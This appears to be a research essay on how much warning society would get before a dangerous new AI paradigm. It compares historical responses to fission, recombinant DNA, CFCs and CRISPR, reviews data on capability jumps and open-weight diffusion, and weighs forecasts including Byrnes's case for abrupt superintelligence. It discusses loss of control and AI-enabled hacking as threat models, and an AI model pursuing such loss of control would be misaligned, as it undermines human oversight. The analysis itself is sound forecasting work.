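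Many scientists protested, but according to the US National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everybody observed the moratorium. About 150 scientists then met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss how to resume the work safely. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, issued guidelines in 1976.

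Scientists had begun discussing the danger before Cohen and Boyer's result, although Russo, in *Reconsidering Asilomar*, calls the response "remarkably swift". *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where Berg lectured on joining DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. Afterwards, about eighty people stayed up until midnight discussing the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering.

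Nobody knows whether three years would have been fast enough for a real disaster, because the accidents that the scientists feared never happened, and NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years. The moratorium also didn't restrain the Soviet Union, which in 1974 founded Biopreparat, an organisation that secretly used the new genetics to develop biological weapons behind a civilian front.

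The danger of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) went unrecognised for more than forty years after the first products containing them went on sale. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators from the 1930s, and later in spray cans, because they did not burn and were not poisonous. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light.

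The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. Casper and colleagues cite the ozone layer as one case in which industry promoted biased science to cast doubt on a risk. In May 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%. A NASA satellite had also picked up the low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production, in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. They later strengthened the treaty into a complete phase-out.

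The response to ozone depletion succeeded even though it began after the damage had started, mainly because the damage built up over decades. Scientists expect Antarctic ozone to take until around 2066 to return to its 1980 level. Waiting to act can work when a harm grows slowly and doesn't become disastrous while people debate what to do.

Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues presented CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, in June 2012, and within seven months other teams had used it in human cells. In early 2015, prominent biologists called on scientists not to create babies from edited embryos. That December, an international summit said it would be irresponsible to do so until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. According to *Trust in Science*, the debate followed much the same course as the one over recombinant DNA, from informal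 discussions to a published letter and then a conference.

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Chinese guidelines already forbade this, as did the law in many other countries. Several American scientists had known about his plans but not made them public. A Chinese court sent him to prison in 2019, and a law that made such experiments a crime took effect in March 2021.

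The births showed the limits of a voluntary rule, though they did not severely harm humanity. Nearly every scientist followed the rule, but one small team did not. That level of compliance works very well if the danger depends on how many people take part, but it gives almost no protection if one group can cause a catastrophe.

### Why some responses were faster

The intervals for the four technologies, in years from each starting date, are:

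| Technology and starting date | Feared or harmful event | Voluntary restraint | National rules | Global treaty in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission: discovery, December 1938 | 6.6 (first bomb test) | 1.5 (US physicists censor papers) | 7.6 (US Atomic Energy Act) | 31.2 (Non-Proliferation Treaty) |
| Recombinant DNA: demonstration, mid-1973 | None known | About 1 (moratorium) | About 3 (NIH guidelines) | About 30 (Cartagena Protocol, on modified organisms) |
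| CFCs: predicted harm, June 1974 | 10.9 (ozone hole reported) | About 1 (one spray-can maker drops CFCs) | About 4 (US spray-can ban) | 14.5 (Montreal Protocol) |
| CRISPR: demonstration, June 2012 | 6.4 (edited babies announced) | 3.4 (summit statement) | 8.7 (Chinese criminal law) | None |

The count for CFCs starts from a warning rather than from their invention, so it leaves out the forty years it took to recognize the danger. The four cases are also all famous, and they are too few to establish a typical speed. But in each case, some specialists agreed on restraint long before any global treaty took effect.

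It helped when a few people or organisations could control what everyone else did. Breit's committee needed only the cooperation of journal editors, since nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal, *Physical Review*. NIH could attach conditions to research grants. A few dozen companies made CFCs, and DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. But CRISPR was cheap enough for thousands of laboratories to use, and no single funder or supplier could stop a determined user.

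The standing of the people who gave the warning probably mattered too. Weart suggests that Joliot's team would have found the secrecy plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it. Berg was a prominent researcher, and he asked colleagues to stop experiments that he could have done himself.

Substitutes made the ozone treaty much easier to agree on. Spray cans could use other gases or a simple pump, and DuPont said in 1986 that it could have alternatives for other uses in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The destruction of Hiroshima was far more shocking than a hole in the ozone layer, but the treaty that followed it took much longer, partly because no government saw a substitute for the atomic bomb.

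Because of the war, scientists accepted censorship that they had rejected a year earlier, and a government spent enormous sums to build the weapon as quickly as possible. Commercial or military competition over AI could similarly lead developers to hide their methods from rivals while hurrying to use them.

### What carries over to AI

If the next AI paradigm comes into wide use one to two years after its first demonstration, and becomes dangerous at about the same time, very few of these responses would have been quick enough. The physicists' censorship took 18 months and the biologists' moratorium about a year. Even the NIH guidelines, which were exceptionally fast for official rules, would have been late.

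Both of the quick responses also had a head start. Szilard had been trying to organise secrecy since 1935, and biologists had been discussing the hazards of joining DNA since at least 1971. Counting from those dates, the first response took about five years and the second about three. These cases are better evidence for preparing before a method works than for waiting until it does.

The time between the discovery of fission and the first atomic bomb probably overstates how much warning a new AI paradigm would give. About 90% of the Manhattan Project's cost went on building factories and producing fissile material. A new AI method that ran well on chips companies already own would not require building that kind of infrastructure first.

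A finished AI system could spread even faster. A country that learned how to build a nuclear bomb still needed years to obtain enough uranium or plutonium, which gave the Non-Proliferation Treaty something to control. Copying an AI model's weights takes no rare material and very little time, so a similar treaty would have much less to control.

The need for chips is the best reason to think that AI might nevertheless be controllable. Training the most advanced models has so far required very large numbers of chips, which only a few firms can afford. Governments could watch those firms, much as negotiators on CFCs could concentrate on a small group of producers. But the need for chips limits training a model much more than using it. It is also a weaker limit on methods that start from an existing model, as DeepSeek's reasoning training did.

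Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences that make AI harder to control than nuclear technology was. Private companies do most AI development, whereas governments funded and controlled early nuclear work. Detecting a nuclear test or the supply of nuclear materials is easier than verifying what an AI developer is doing. AI also has much greater economic value than nuclear technology had in the 1940s, so restraint means giving up more. They also argue that some differences make AI easier to control, because today's great powers know more about each other, and have less directly opposed interests, than the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Second World War.

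Joliot refused Szilard for reasons a modern AI company would recognize. His team doubted that its competitors would keep their promises, feared losing funding if it held back, and thought the secret was already out. A pact among AI developers would be more likely to succeed if each could check that the others were complying. Developers would have to design and test these checks before a new method appeared, because there may be little time afterward. The dispute over publishing the neutron results lasted only about three weeks.

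## How abruptly capabilities grow and how quickly they spread

Older technologies rarely improved in large, sudden jumps, according to the AI Impacts study. Researchers can test models released over several years to check whether the same is true of AI, and they can measure how quickly a new ability spreads beyond its developers. People have a better chance of seeing danger approach if abilities grow gradually, and they have longer to act after the first dangerous system appears if abilities also spread slowly.

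### Waves and tides

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech group tested 41 language models on ordinary paid work. They started with a US government list of the tasks in each occupation, kept those that a language model might speed up by at least 10%, and turned 6,648 of them into short written assignments. People with experience in the occupation, who weren't told that AI had written the answers, gave 60,845 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager could use the answer without edits.

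About 60% of the answers were usable, and the length of the task made surprisingly little difference. For a task that takes a person *t* minutes, the fitted curve is

log-odds of a usable answer = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ *t*

where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The formula gives 68% for a ten-minute task, 62% for a task of 100 minutes and 55% for one of 1,000 minutes, which is about two working days. Newer models improved on short and long tasks by similar amounts. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the leading models' success on tasks of an hour and a half rose from about 60% to just over 70%. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a rising tide. In the alternative, a crashing wave, models go from nearly always failing at some kind of task to nearly always succeeding within a short time.

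METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, found a pattern closer to a wave. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues tested models on research and programming tasks, and their data give a slope of −1.08, compared with MIT's −0.27. If a model succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks, it would succeed at 34% of ten-hour tasks on METR's slope and 53% on MIT's.

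The slope also affects how sudden progress feels. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task a model could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. On their flat curve, a year at this pace raises success on a given task only from 60% to 68%, while on METR's steeper curve it would raise it to 86%. In the second case, many workers would feel that AI had suddenly learned to do the task.

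Mertens and colleagues ruled out some explanations for the difference. METR's slope hardly changes without its shortest tasks, and the workers' estimates of task length would have to be wrong by a typical factor of 5.5 to hide a slope that steep. The most likely explanation is that the tasks are of different kinds. Many programming tasks have one correct outcome and require a chain of dependent steps, so a single mistake can ruin the result, whereas a training plan with one weak paragraph may still be usable.

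The MIT method also removed much of what makes long work difficult. Each assignment had to fit all the necessary information into about 150 words, and the model gave a single answer of at most 700 words. It never had to open a file, use other software or notice a mistake it had made hours earlier. The results are good evidence about written office work, but breaking into a computer network is much more like METR's tasks. The newest model in the MIT data also dates from August 2025, before any of the models behind the attacks of autumn 2026.

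### What DeepMind means by continuity

Google DeepMind's safety plan depends on the assumption that general capability will grow smoothly with its inputs, though not necessarily slowly in calendar time. Shah and colleagues call this "approximate continuity", which allows for surprises that are not too large, frequent or general. DeepMind wants to test safeguards on today's systems and then rely on them, with adjustments, for slightly better ones. Most of that work would still be usable after a surprise in one skill, but a jump in many skills at once would produce a system unlike any on which DeepMind had tested its safeguards.

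Performance on a narrow skill should improve more abruptly than average performance across many skills. Even so, Shah and colleagues report that models have rarely gone from random guessing to scoring above 90% on a narrow skill in one step.

Some apparent jumps also come from the scoring, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the task 11% of the time. At 95% per step it completes the task 60% of the time, and at 99% it does so 90% of the time. The score rises sharply even though the underlying skill improves smoothly. The jump still matters if the task is a ten-step attack, because the attack does the most harm when all ten steps succeed.

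Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a broader objection to claims about jumps. AI capability has no scale with equal steps, like degrees of temperature, so whether a new model is a leap or a small step depends on the measure. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes how Anthropic's index and a similar one from Epoch AI give different answers about recent progress, perhaps because Anthropic's contains more programming and Epoch's depends more on mathematics. Warning time is less vulnerable to this objection than general claims about progress are, because it can be measured using dates. Testers can choose a dangerous task in advance and record when a model first completes it.

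### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 is an uncomfortable case for anyone who hopes that continuity will provide time. The test puts a system into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that leading models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026. The later scores of OpenAI's models were much higher:

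| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at the time | Under 1% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For November, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also reports the 100% score, and Mowshowitz quotes both scores from ARC Prize.

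In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted set-up preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, so the model can reuse earlier work. At medium effort, the change raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 38.6% to 98.4% and cut the cost of the test from about $48,000 to $19,000.

GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% without the adapted version of this surrounding software, or harness, about six months after the best models had scored almost nothing. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness for the score, but it accounts for the last third or so. The harness's effect is a separate problem for anyone who relies on tests as a warning. A tester who used only the standard set-up would have badly underestimated what the same model could do once someone changed how it stored its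 reasoning, which needs no further training.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't strictly refute approximate continuity, because it measures a fairly narrow set of skills, inputs were growing quickly, and DeepMind's assumption allows some surprises. But Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe another recent case in *The Epoch Brief*. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. A regulator who checked such scores once a year could have missed the whole change.

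Broader measures have changed less abruptly. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), analyzes the companies separately and finds that OpenAI's progress became roughly twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's did in late 2025.

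Reasoning training, the most recent change large enough for people to call a new paradigm, mostly appeared in these indices as a steeper slope. A steeper slope is gentler than a jump but may be harder to recognise, because one model above the trend could be a fluke, and analysts need several more before they can tell that the trend has changed.

Small departures from a trend can matter, too. Before Claude Mythos Preview, the best scores on Anthropic's index were rising by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend, so it arrived about five months (0.43 years) early. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post, gives a similar figure in its title. AI Impacts calls a jump substantial only if it exceeds ten years, so this one is negligible by that standard. Yet Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too good at hacking to release, and five months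 is a large part of a lead time if the whole lead time is only a year or two.

Capabilities could grow even faster as AI does more of the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that the jump from one model to the next could become much larger than it is today, while the institutions that have to respond may be no faster. Evidence of how much AI has already sped up research is hard to interpret. METR had unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

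*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI itself. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because a company whose researchers have more ideas to test will also buy more compute to test them. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so quadrupling research labour without adding compute for experiments would speed up progress only about 2.1 times. nostalgebraist suspects that much of the acceleration is the effect of reasoning training, which came a year later at Anthropic than at OpenAI. If so, the acceleration could be a one-time change of pace rather than the start of a feedback loop.

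### How long others take to catch up

Once a company sells a model with a new ability, people can usually download a comparable model within months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high on a combined index and the day the open model's weights became public. DeepSeek's R1 had a fairly typical lag of 130 days, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 175. The best open-weight model at the start of December 2026, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only 64 days behind when it was released in early November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, since it increases every day until somebody releases a better open model.

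Hacking ability seems to spread more slowly. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI published that estimate in October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, so the gap may have narrowed since.

Even seven months is short if defenders must repair the world's software in that time. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026 to give them time. If open-weight models trailed it by the lag Barry measured, a comparable one would be free to download by about November. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that an open-weight model has already turned published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. By the end of October, after a series of disclosures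 of critical software flaws, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) said that the cyber risks of AI models had started to materialise.

Some abilities spread as code that other people can adapt. The winning team in the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra scored on the standard set-up. The team had an advantage because it built its program for this one test, but nine months earlier no leading model had reached 1%. Faisal reports that the winning programs are open source and run without an internet connection.

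All of these lags are measured from a public release, but companies have better models in private. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, the last well ahead of the company's best public model. The gap between the best model in any laboratory and the best free one is therefore larger than Raschka's figures.

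### Why slow adoption does not delay misuse

Businesses and public services take up AI much more slowly than the best models improve. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Adoption also varies a great deal between industries. Mertens and colleagues give some of the reasons. Their assignments included everything the model needed, but a real employer has to collect that information, connect the model to existing systems and satisfy regulators, which may cost more than the labour saved. Software companies can do much of this quickly, but it takes longer in a hospital, which has confidential records, old equipment and patients who could die if the model is wrong.

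Slow adoption gives society time to deal with some harms. If hospitals introduce a diagnostic system one ward at a time, doctors can find its mistakes before it has diagnosed millions of people. Workers may also have years to retrain, and Mertens and colleagues reasonably think governments still have time to act on job losses.

A criminal can use AI to attack a hospital that hasn't adopted any AI itself. The criminal can run an open-weight model on rented chips and aim it at the hospital's existing computers, with no procurement process, safety trial or fear of being sued for a wrong answer. A hospital that adopts technology slowly may even be easier to attack if it is also slow to install security updates.

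Attackers can also use a model long before it is reliable enough for a hospital. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into any one organisation. No hospital would buy a tool that failed nine times out of ten. But if the attacker tries thirty organisations and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

In practice the attempts would not be fully independent, because a model that misses one kind of weakness will miss it everywhere. Even so, careful users and attackers judge the same model by very different standards. In the MIT data, leading models in mid-2024 could complete tasks of an hour and a half with 60% success, but they did not reach 80% on tasks longer than about five minutes. An employer who needed reliability could use them only for five-minute jobs, while someone who could tolerate failing 40% of the time could use them for much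 longer ones.

Slow adoption elsewhere doesn't delay loss of control inside an AI company, because AI companies are among the fastest adopters of their own products. Chan and colleagues cite Google's figure that AI generates half of the company's new code.

### Better methods or more compute

Algorithmic progress affects both how fast leading models improve and how soon others can afford to copy them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many models and tests on one scale of ability and difficulty, so that even models that never took the same test can be compared. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in two years. Such estimates usually credit algorithms with any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain, including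 gains from better training data.

If training compute grows fourfold a year, as in the estimate DeepMind cites, and efficiency grows sixfold, efficiency accounts for about 56% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale (ln 6 ÷ ln 24). The online essay *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of perhaps 60% or 80% for this share.

Anthropic's recent figures support the higher end. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, said on the same day that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That is at most five times the estimate for GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022. Fourfold growth each year for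 four years would have multiplied GPT-4's compute by 256. A reply in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". But some of the models below 10²⁶ operations advanced the frontier, so progress clearly does not require a large increase in the compute for a single training run. This also makes compute a weaker basis for legal thresholds.

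Research suggests that a few algorithmic changes improve AI efficiency far more than the rest. An earlier study estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations in small models and added others from published work, but could explain less than a hundredfold gain. They then compared the transformer at several sizes with the LSTM, an older network that reads text one word at a time, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. After allowing for this, they could explain a gain of almost 7,000-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers.

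This counts against Robin Hanson's expectation that progress comes mainly from many small advances, at least for efficiency at large scale. Hanson could reasonably reply that the switch produced its gains only after years of smaller engineering improvements.

Scale dependence also helps explain why a first demonstration can look unimpressive. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of a network for each word, might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A laboratory that tried it only on a small model would see almost no benefit. The first transformer used even less compute than the smaller of these runs. Researchers looking for the next paradigm would therefore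 learn more from testing a new method at several sizes than from a single score, because an advantage that grows with size suggests how a much larger run might perform.

### Measurements from one paradigm

Nearly all of these figures describe neural networks that learn from text, and most of those networks are transformers. The comparison with the LSTM involves two different designs, but both are forms of deep learning. Nobody has measured a slope, a rate of efficiency gain or a copying lag for a method that replaces language models. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects these trends will not carry over to such a method.

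Some of the measurements would probably apply to a new kind of AI better than others. Trained weights are a file, so people could copy the new kind as easily as the present kind if it also ran on ordinary chips. How long rivals would need to build their own version is less certain. DeepSeek followed OpenAI quickly because it already had a suitable base model and was working on similar training. A secret method based on unfamiliar ideas might take much longer to reproduce, and one that needed little compute might take less time, because far more groups could try.

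The trend in the best score could be the least useful warning. A new method may improve faster than language models for years while still performing worse, and a chart of the best score would not show that progress until the new method took the lead. In the same way, the record for crossing the Atlantic did not reflect progress in aeroplanes until they broke it.

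## Forecasts of when a new paradigm will come and how fast it will move

Arguments about AI often mix up forecasts of when a new paradigm will appear with forecasts of how quickly it will then become dangerous. The arrival date determines how long people have to prepare beforehand, but whether they can safely wait for the method to appear depends on how long it then takes to become dangerous. If a method appears in 2046 and becomes dangerous a year later, people who waited for it will have one year to respond, the same as if it had appeared in 2027.

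### Researchers who doubt current methods

The best-known evidence that AI needs a new paradigm is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). A panel of 24 experienced researchers worked on the association's report from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and also collected opinions from the wider field (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

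The question did not ask about dates, although people who think AGI is far off like to cite this figure. A researcher who expected a new method in 2028 and one who expected it in 2080 could both have answered "very unlikely". The phrase "current approaches" is also vague. OpenAI released its first reasoning model while the panel was at work, and respondents may have disagreed about whether reasoning training counted as a current approach.

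The sample also has problems. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 475 people took part, 67% of them academics and 53% from North America. Only 19% worked for companies, which train nearly all the leading models. Academics may be less biased than people with shares in an AI company, but they also see new results later. AAAI (2025) explains that participants chose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31% chose AI with a physical body, for example, so the 76% could come from far fewer than 475 people.

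The survey is still decent evidence that many researchers see gaps in current systems. The panel's list of gaps includes poor long-term planning and an inability to keep learning after training. Respondents were concerned about risk despite their doubts about LLMs. Given a choice, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

### How long until the next discovery?

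Writing in Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that LLMs will never be enough, and asks how soon a replacement might come. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. The rule follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the thing's whole life. If a paradigm has lasted *t* years and will last *x* more, the share of its life that is already over is *t*/(*t* + *x*). On that assumption, the share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so

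chance of lasting more than *x* further years = *t* ÷ (*t* + *x*).

This chance is one half when *x* equals *t*, so the median wait is as long as the paradigm's present age. It is three quarters when *x* equals *t*/3, which leaves a 25% chance of a wait shorter than a third of that age. Alexander counts nine years since the transformer and sixteen since modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010. That gives a 25% chance of a change as big as the transformer within 3 years, and of one as big as deep learning within about 5. The formula gives these chances for other periods:

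| Chance of a new paradigm within | As big as the transformer (*t* = 9) | As big as deep learning (*t* = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 6% |
| 3 years | 25% | 16% |
| 5 years | 36% | 24% |
| 10 years | 53% | 38% |
| 20 years | 69% | 56% |

The physicist J. Richard Gott applied the same reasoning to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. The formula gave a 50% chance that the wall would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell after 20. The formula does less well on AI's history. Alexander's list of landmark discoveries has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. Someone using the formula in 1976 would have expected the next landmark around 1985 and given only a 21% chance that it would take until 2010 or later. In 2016, six years after deep learning, the formula would have given a 14% chance of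 another landmark within a year, and the transformer arrived in 2017. These two misses don't refute the formula, but its range is so wide that hardly any outcome could.

The assumption that we are asking at a random moment is doubtful, since people are asking about the next paradigm now because AI is changing so fast. But the short end of the forecast doesn't depend much on that assumption. If changes as big as the transformer arrived at random, once every nine years on average, there would be a 25% chance of one within 2.6 years. If they arrived once every sixteen years on average, there would be the same chance of one within 4.6 years.

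The starting date makes a much bigger difference. Dating deep learning from the 1986 backpropagation paper makes it 40 years old and moves the 25% point to 13 years. If reasoning training counts as a paradigm, the formula gives a 25% chance of another change of that size within nine months. The formula can't be used to determine how large a change should count, which is most of what the two sides disagree about.

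Alexander considers his numbers an upper bound on the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate and AI is starting to help them. If research effort has grown by 30% a year since 2017 and continues to do so, and the paradigm's age is measured in effort instead of years, the wait for a 25% chance of a change as big as the transformer falls from three years to one. The wait for a 50% chance falls from nine years to two and a half. This calculation assumes that discoveries don't get harder to make. Alexander responds that in most fields the growing number of researchers roughly cancels out the growing difficulty, which would bring the wait for a 25% chance back to three years.

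The calculation also counts any change of the right size, including one that leads nowhere near human-level AI. If only half of such changes led to human-level AI, the chance that the next one arrives within three years and leads there would be about 12%. That is still too high to treat a dead end for LLMs as a guarantee of decades of safety.

Alexander adds that laboratories may not need to wait for a discovery. If LLMs stopped improving with more compute, he expects that laboratories would spend a few confused months trying the many proposals they already had, and that progress would then continue from roughly where it left off. This is plausible only if one of those proposals works at a large scale, which capsule networks, for example, never did.

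### Byrnes's case for almost no warning

Alexander assumes that a replacement for LLMs would start at the level LLMs had reached and improve at about the same rate. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, expects a much more abrupt change. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that a small group could go from a method nobody cares about to superintelligence in zero to two years.

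Byrnes bases his argument on the human brain. People can found companies and invent sciences without anything more intelligent keeping them on track, and he doesn't think LLMs will ever manage that. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, seems to be a fairly uniform learning system repeated about 100 million times. The instructions for building it must fit in a genome of some 25,000 genes, along with those for the rest of the body. Humans also diverged from chimpanzees too recently for evolution to have added very much. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple learning algorithm, far better than today's, that nobody has discovered yet.

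Byrnes also argues that this algorithm would need very little compute, regardless of the trends for LLMs. He guesses that a system with human-level ability could learn from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, using a thousandth of the compute used to train a leading LLM in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute would be about 2 × 10²² operations. Ten modern chips could perform these in two months for roughly $28,000, at the speed and price assumed earlier for a run of GPT-4's size. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world would be able to train such a system once they knew how.

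The third step explains why nobody would notice in time. LLMs became useful quickly because they imitate what people have written. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Byrnes also mentions deaf children in Nicaragua who, without a grammatical language to copy, created a new one. A system that learns like this would be useless for a long time, during which it would have to compete for attention with very good LLMs. But its progress would have no reason to stop at the human level, because it was never copying humans.

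Byrnes thinks the new method would be almost finished by the time it did anything that LLMs couldn't. He puts the remaining work at between 0 and 30 person-years, which fifteen people could do in two years at most. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on LLMs, the same work takes millions of person-years. Developers could make the system bigger and faster, copy it and combine what the copies had learned. They could also draw on about 100,000 neuroscience papers whose details would suddenly make sense. He doesn't rule out that a single training run could go from doing something LLMs can't to being finished within a week. Companies might not have begun using the system internally by then.

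In July 2026, Byrnes added a reply to the objection that LLMs improved through a long series of better algorithms. He argues that to the extent this is true, it is because LLMs rely on huge amounts of data and compute, which a brain-like system would not need.

His estimate of when this will happen is much less dramatic, "probably 5 to 25 years", and he says that nobody knows. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument and still think the danger is decades away, but they would have to start on safeguards before the method looked important.

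The brain proves that a learning system of its kind can exist, but it is much weaker evidence of how much compute one would need. Byrnes doesn't defend his compute estimate in the post, and other guesses are far higher. One commenter puts the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would cost around $200,000. Another common guess is that the brain performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, which comes to about 10²⁷ over thirty years, or nearly 50 times GPT-4's training compute. Thousands of organisations could still afford a training run at the commenter's figure, but only a few companies could at the highest one, so a government would know which companies to watch.

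### The case for a slower transition

The most detailed reply is a comment under *Foom & Doom 1*. The commenter expects a weaker version of any new paradigm to come first and developers to combine it with LLMs to get results sooner. Progress might speed up, but it would be visible. The first working version would also be inefficient, so it would need an enormous cluster. More than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, some company would have used far more chips to build a system that automated much of AI research.

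The commenter also doubts that a simple algorithm can be quickly developed into a powerful system. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, but getting from that core to the present models took many years. Go-playing programs took years to improve from ordinary human ability to the level of the best players, and the first AlphaGo began by imitating human games. For later versions that learned without human games, the commenter estimates that getting from skilled play to far above the world champion's level took perhaps 30 to 300 times more compute.

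The delay from a factor of 300 depends on how many chips the new method needs at first. If the first version that rivals a skilled person runs on ten chips, 300 times more is 3,000 chips, which a leading laboratory already has. If it needs 100,000 chips, the developer would have to find 30 million or wait for better algorithms. The slower forecast therefore relies on the first working version needing many chips, while Byrnes's relies on it needing few. Past AI methods mostly support the commenter's slower forecast, because new abilities have usually appeared first in the largest training runs, but those methods all belonged to deep learning.

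Another commenter argues that natural selection keeps a change only if it is useful at the time, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it evolved. If there were twenty parts, researchers who had found five might have a system about as capable as an unskilled worker, with fifteen parts still to discover. A third reader compares this to a steam engine. Inventors developed it through cruder engines that worked, but if someone copies a finished engine piece by piece, the copy may not work until the last piece is in place.

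Byrnes accepts that early versions of a new paradigm will work badly, but argues that a bad version will look like one more obscure research project because it won't do anything LLMs can't. His argument gets stronger every year, because as LLMs improve, a new method has to achieve more before anyone outside the field pays attention, and it may be closer to dangerous by then. A bad first version therefore provides useful warning only if somebody is deliberately testing methods that still perform worse than LLMs.

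His argument against hybrids is less convincing. He expects that adding imitation to a brain-like system would hinder it, much as a child would learn less by repeating every sentence it heard. Even if that is true of a child, a company has a strong reason to try hybrids if it can sell a half-finished method by attaching it to an LLM. Reasoning training began in roughly this way. If such combinations work even moderately well, the new paradigm will probably first appear as a better product.

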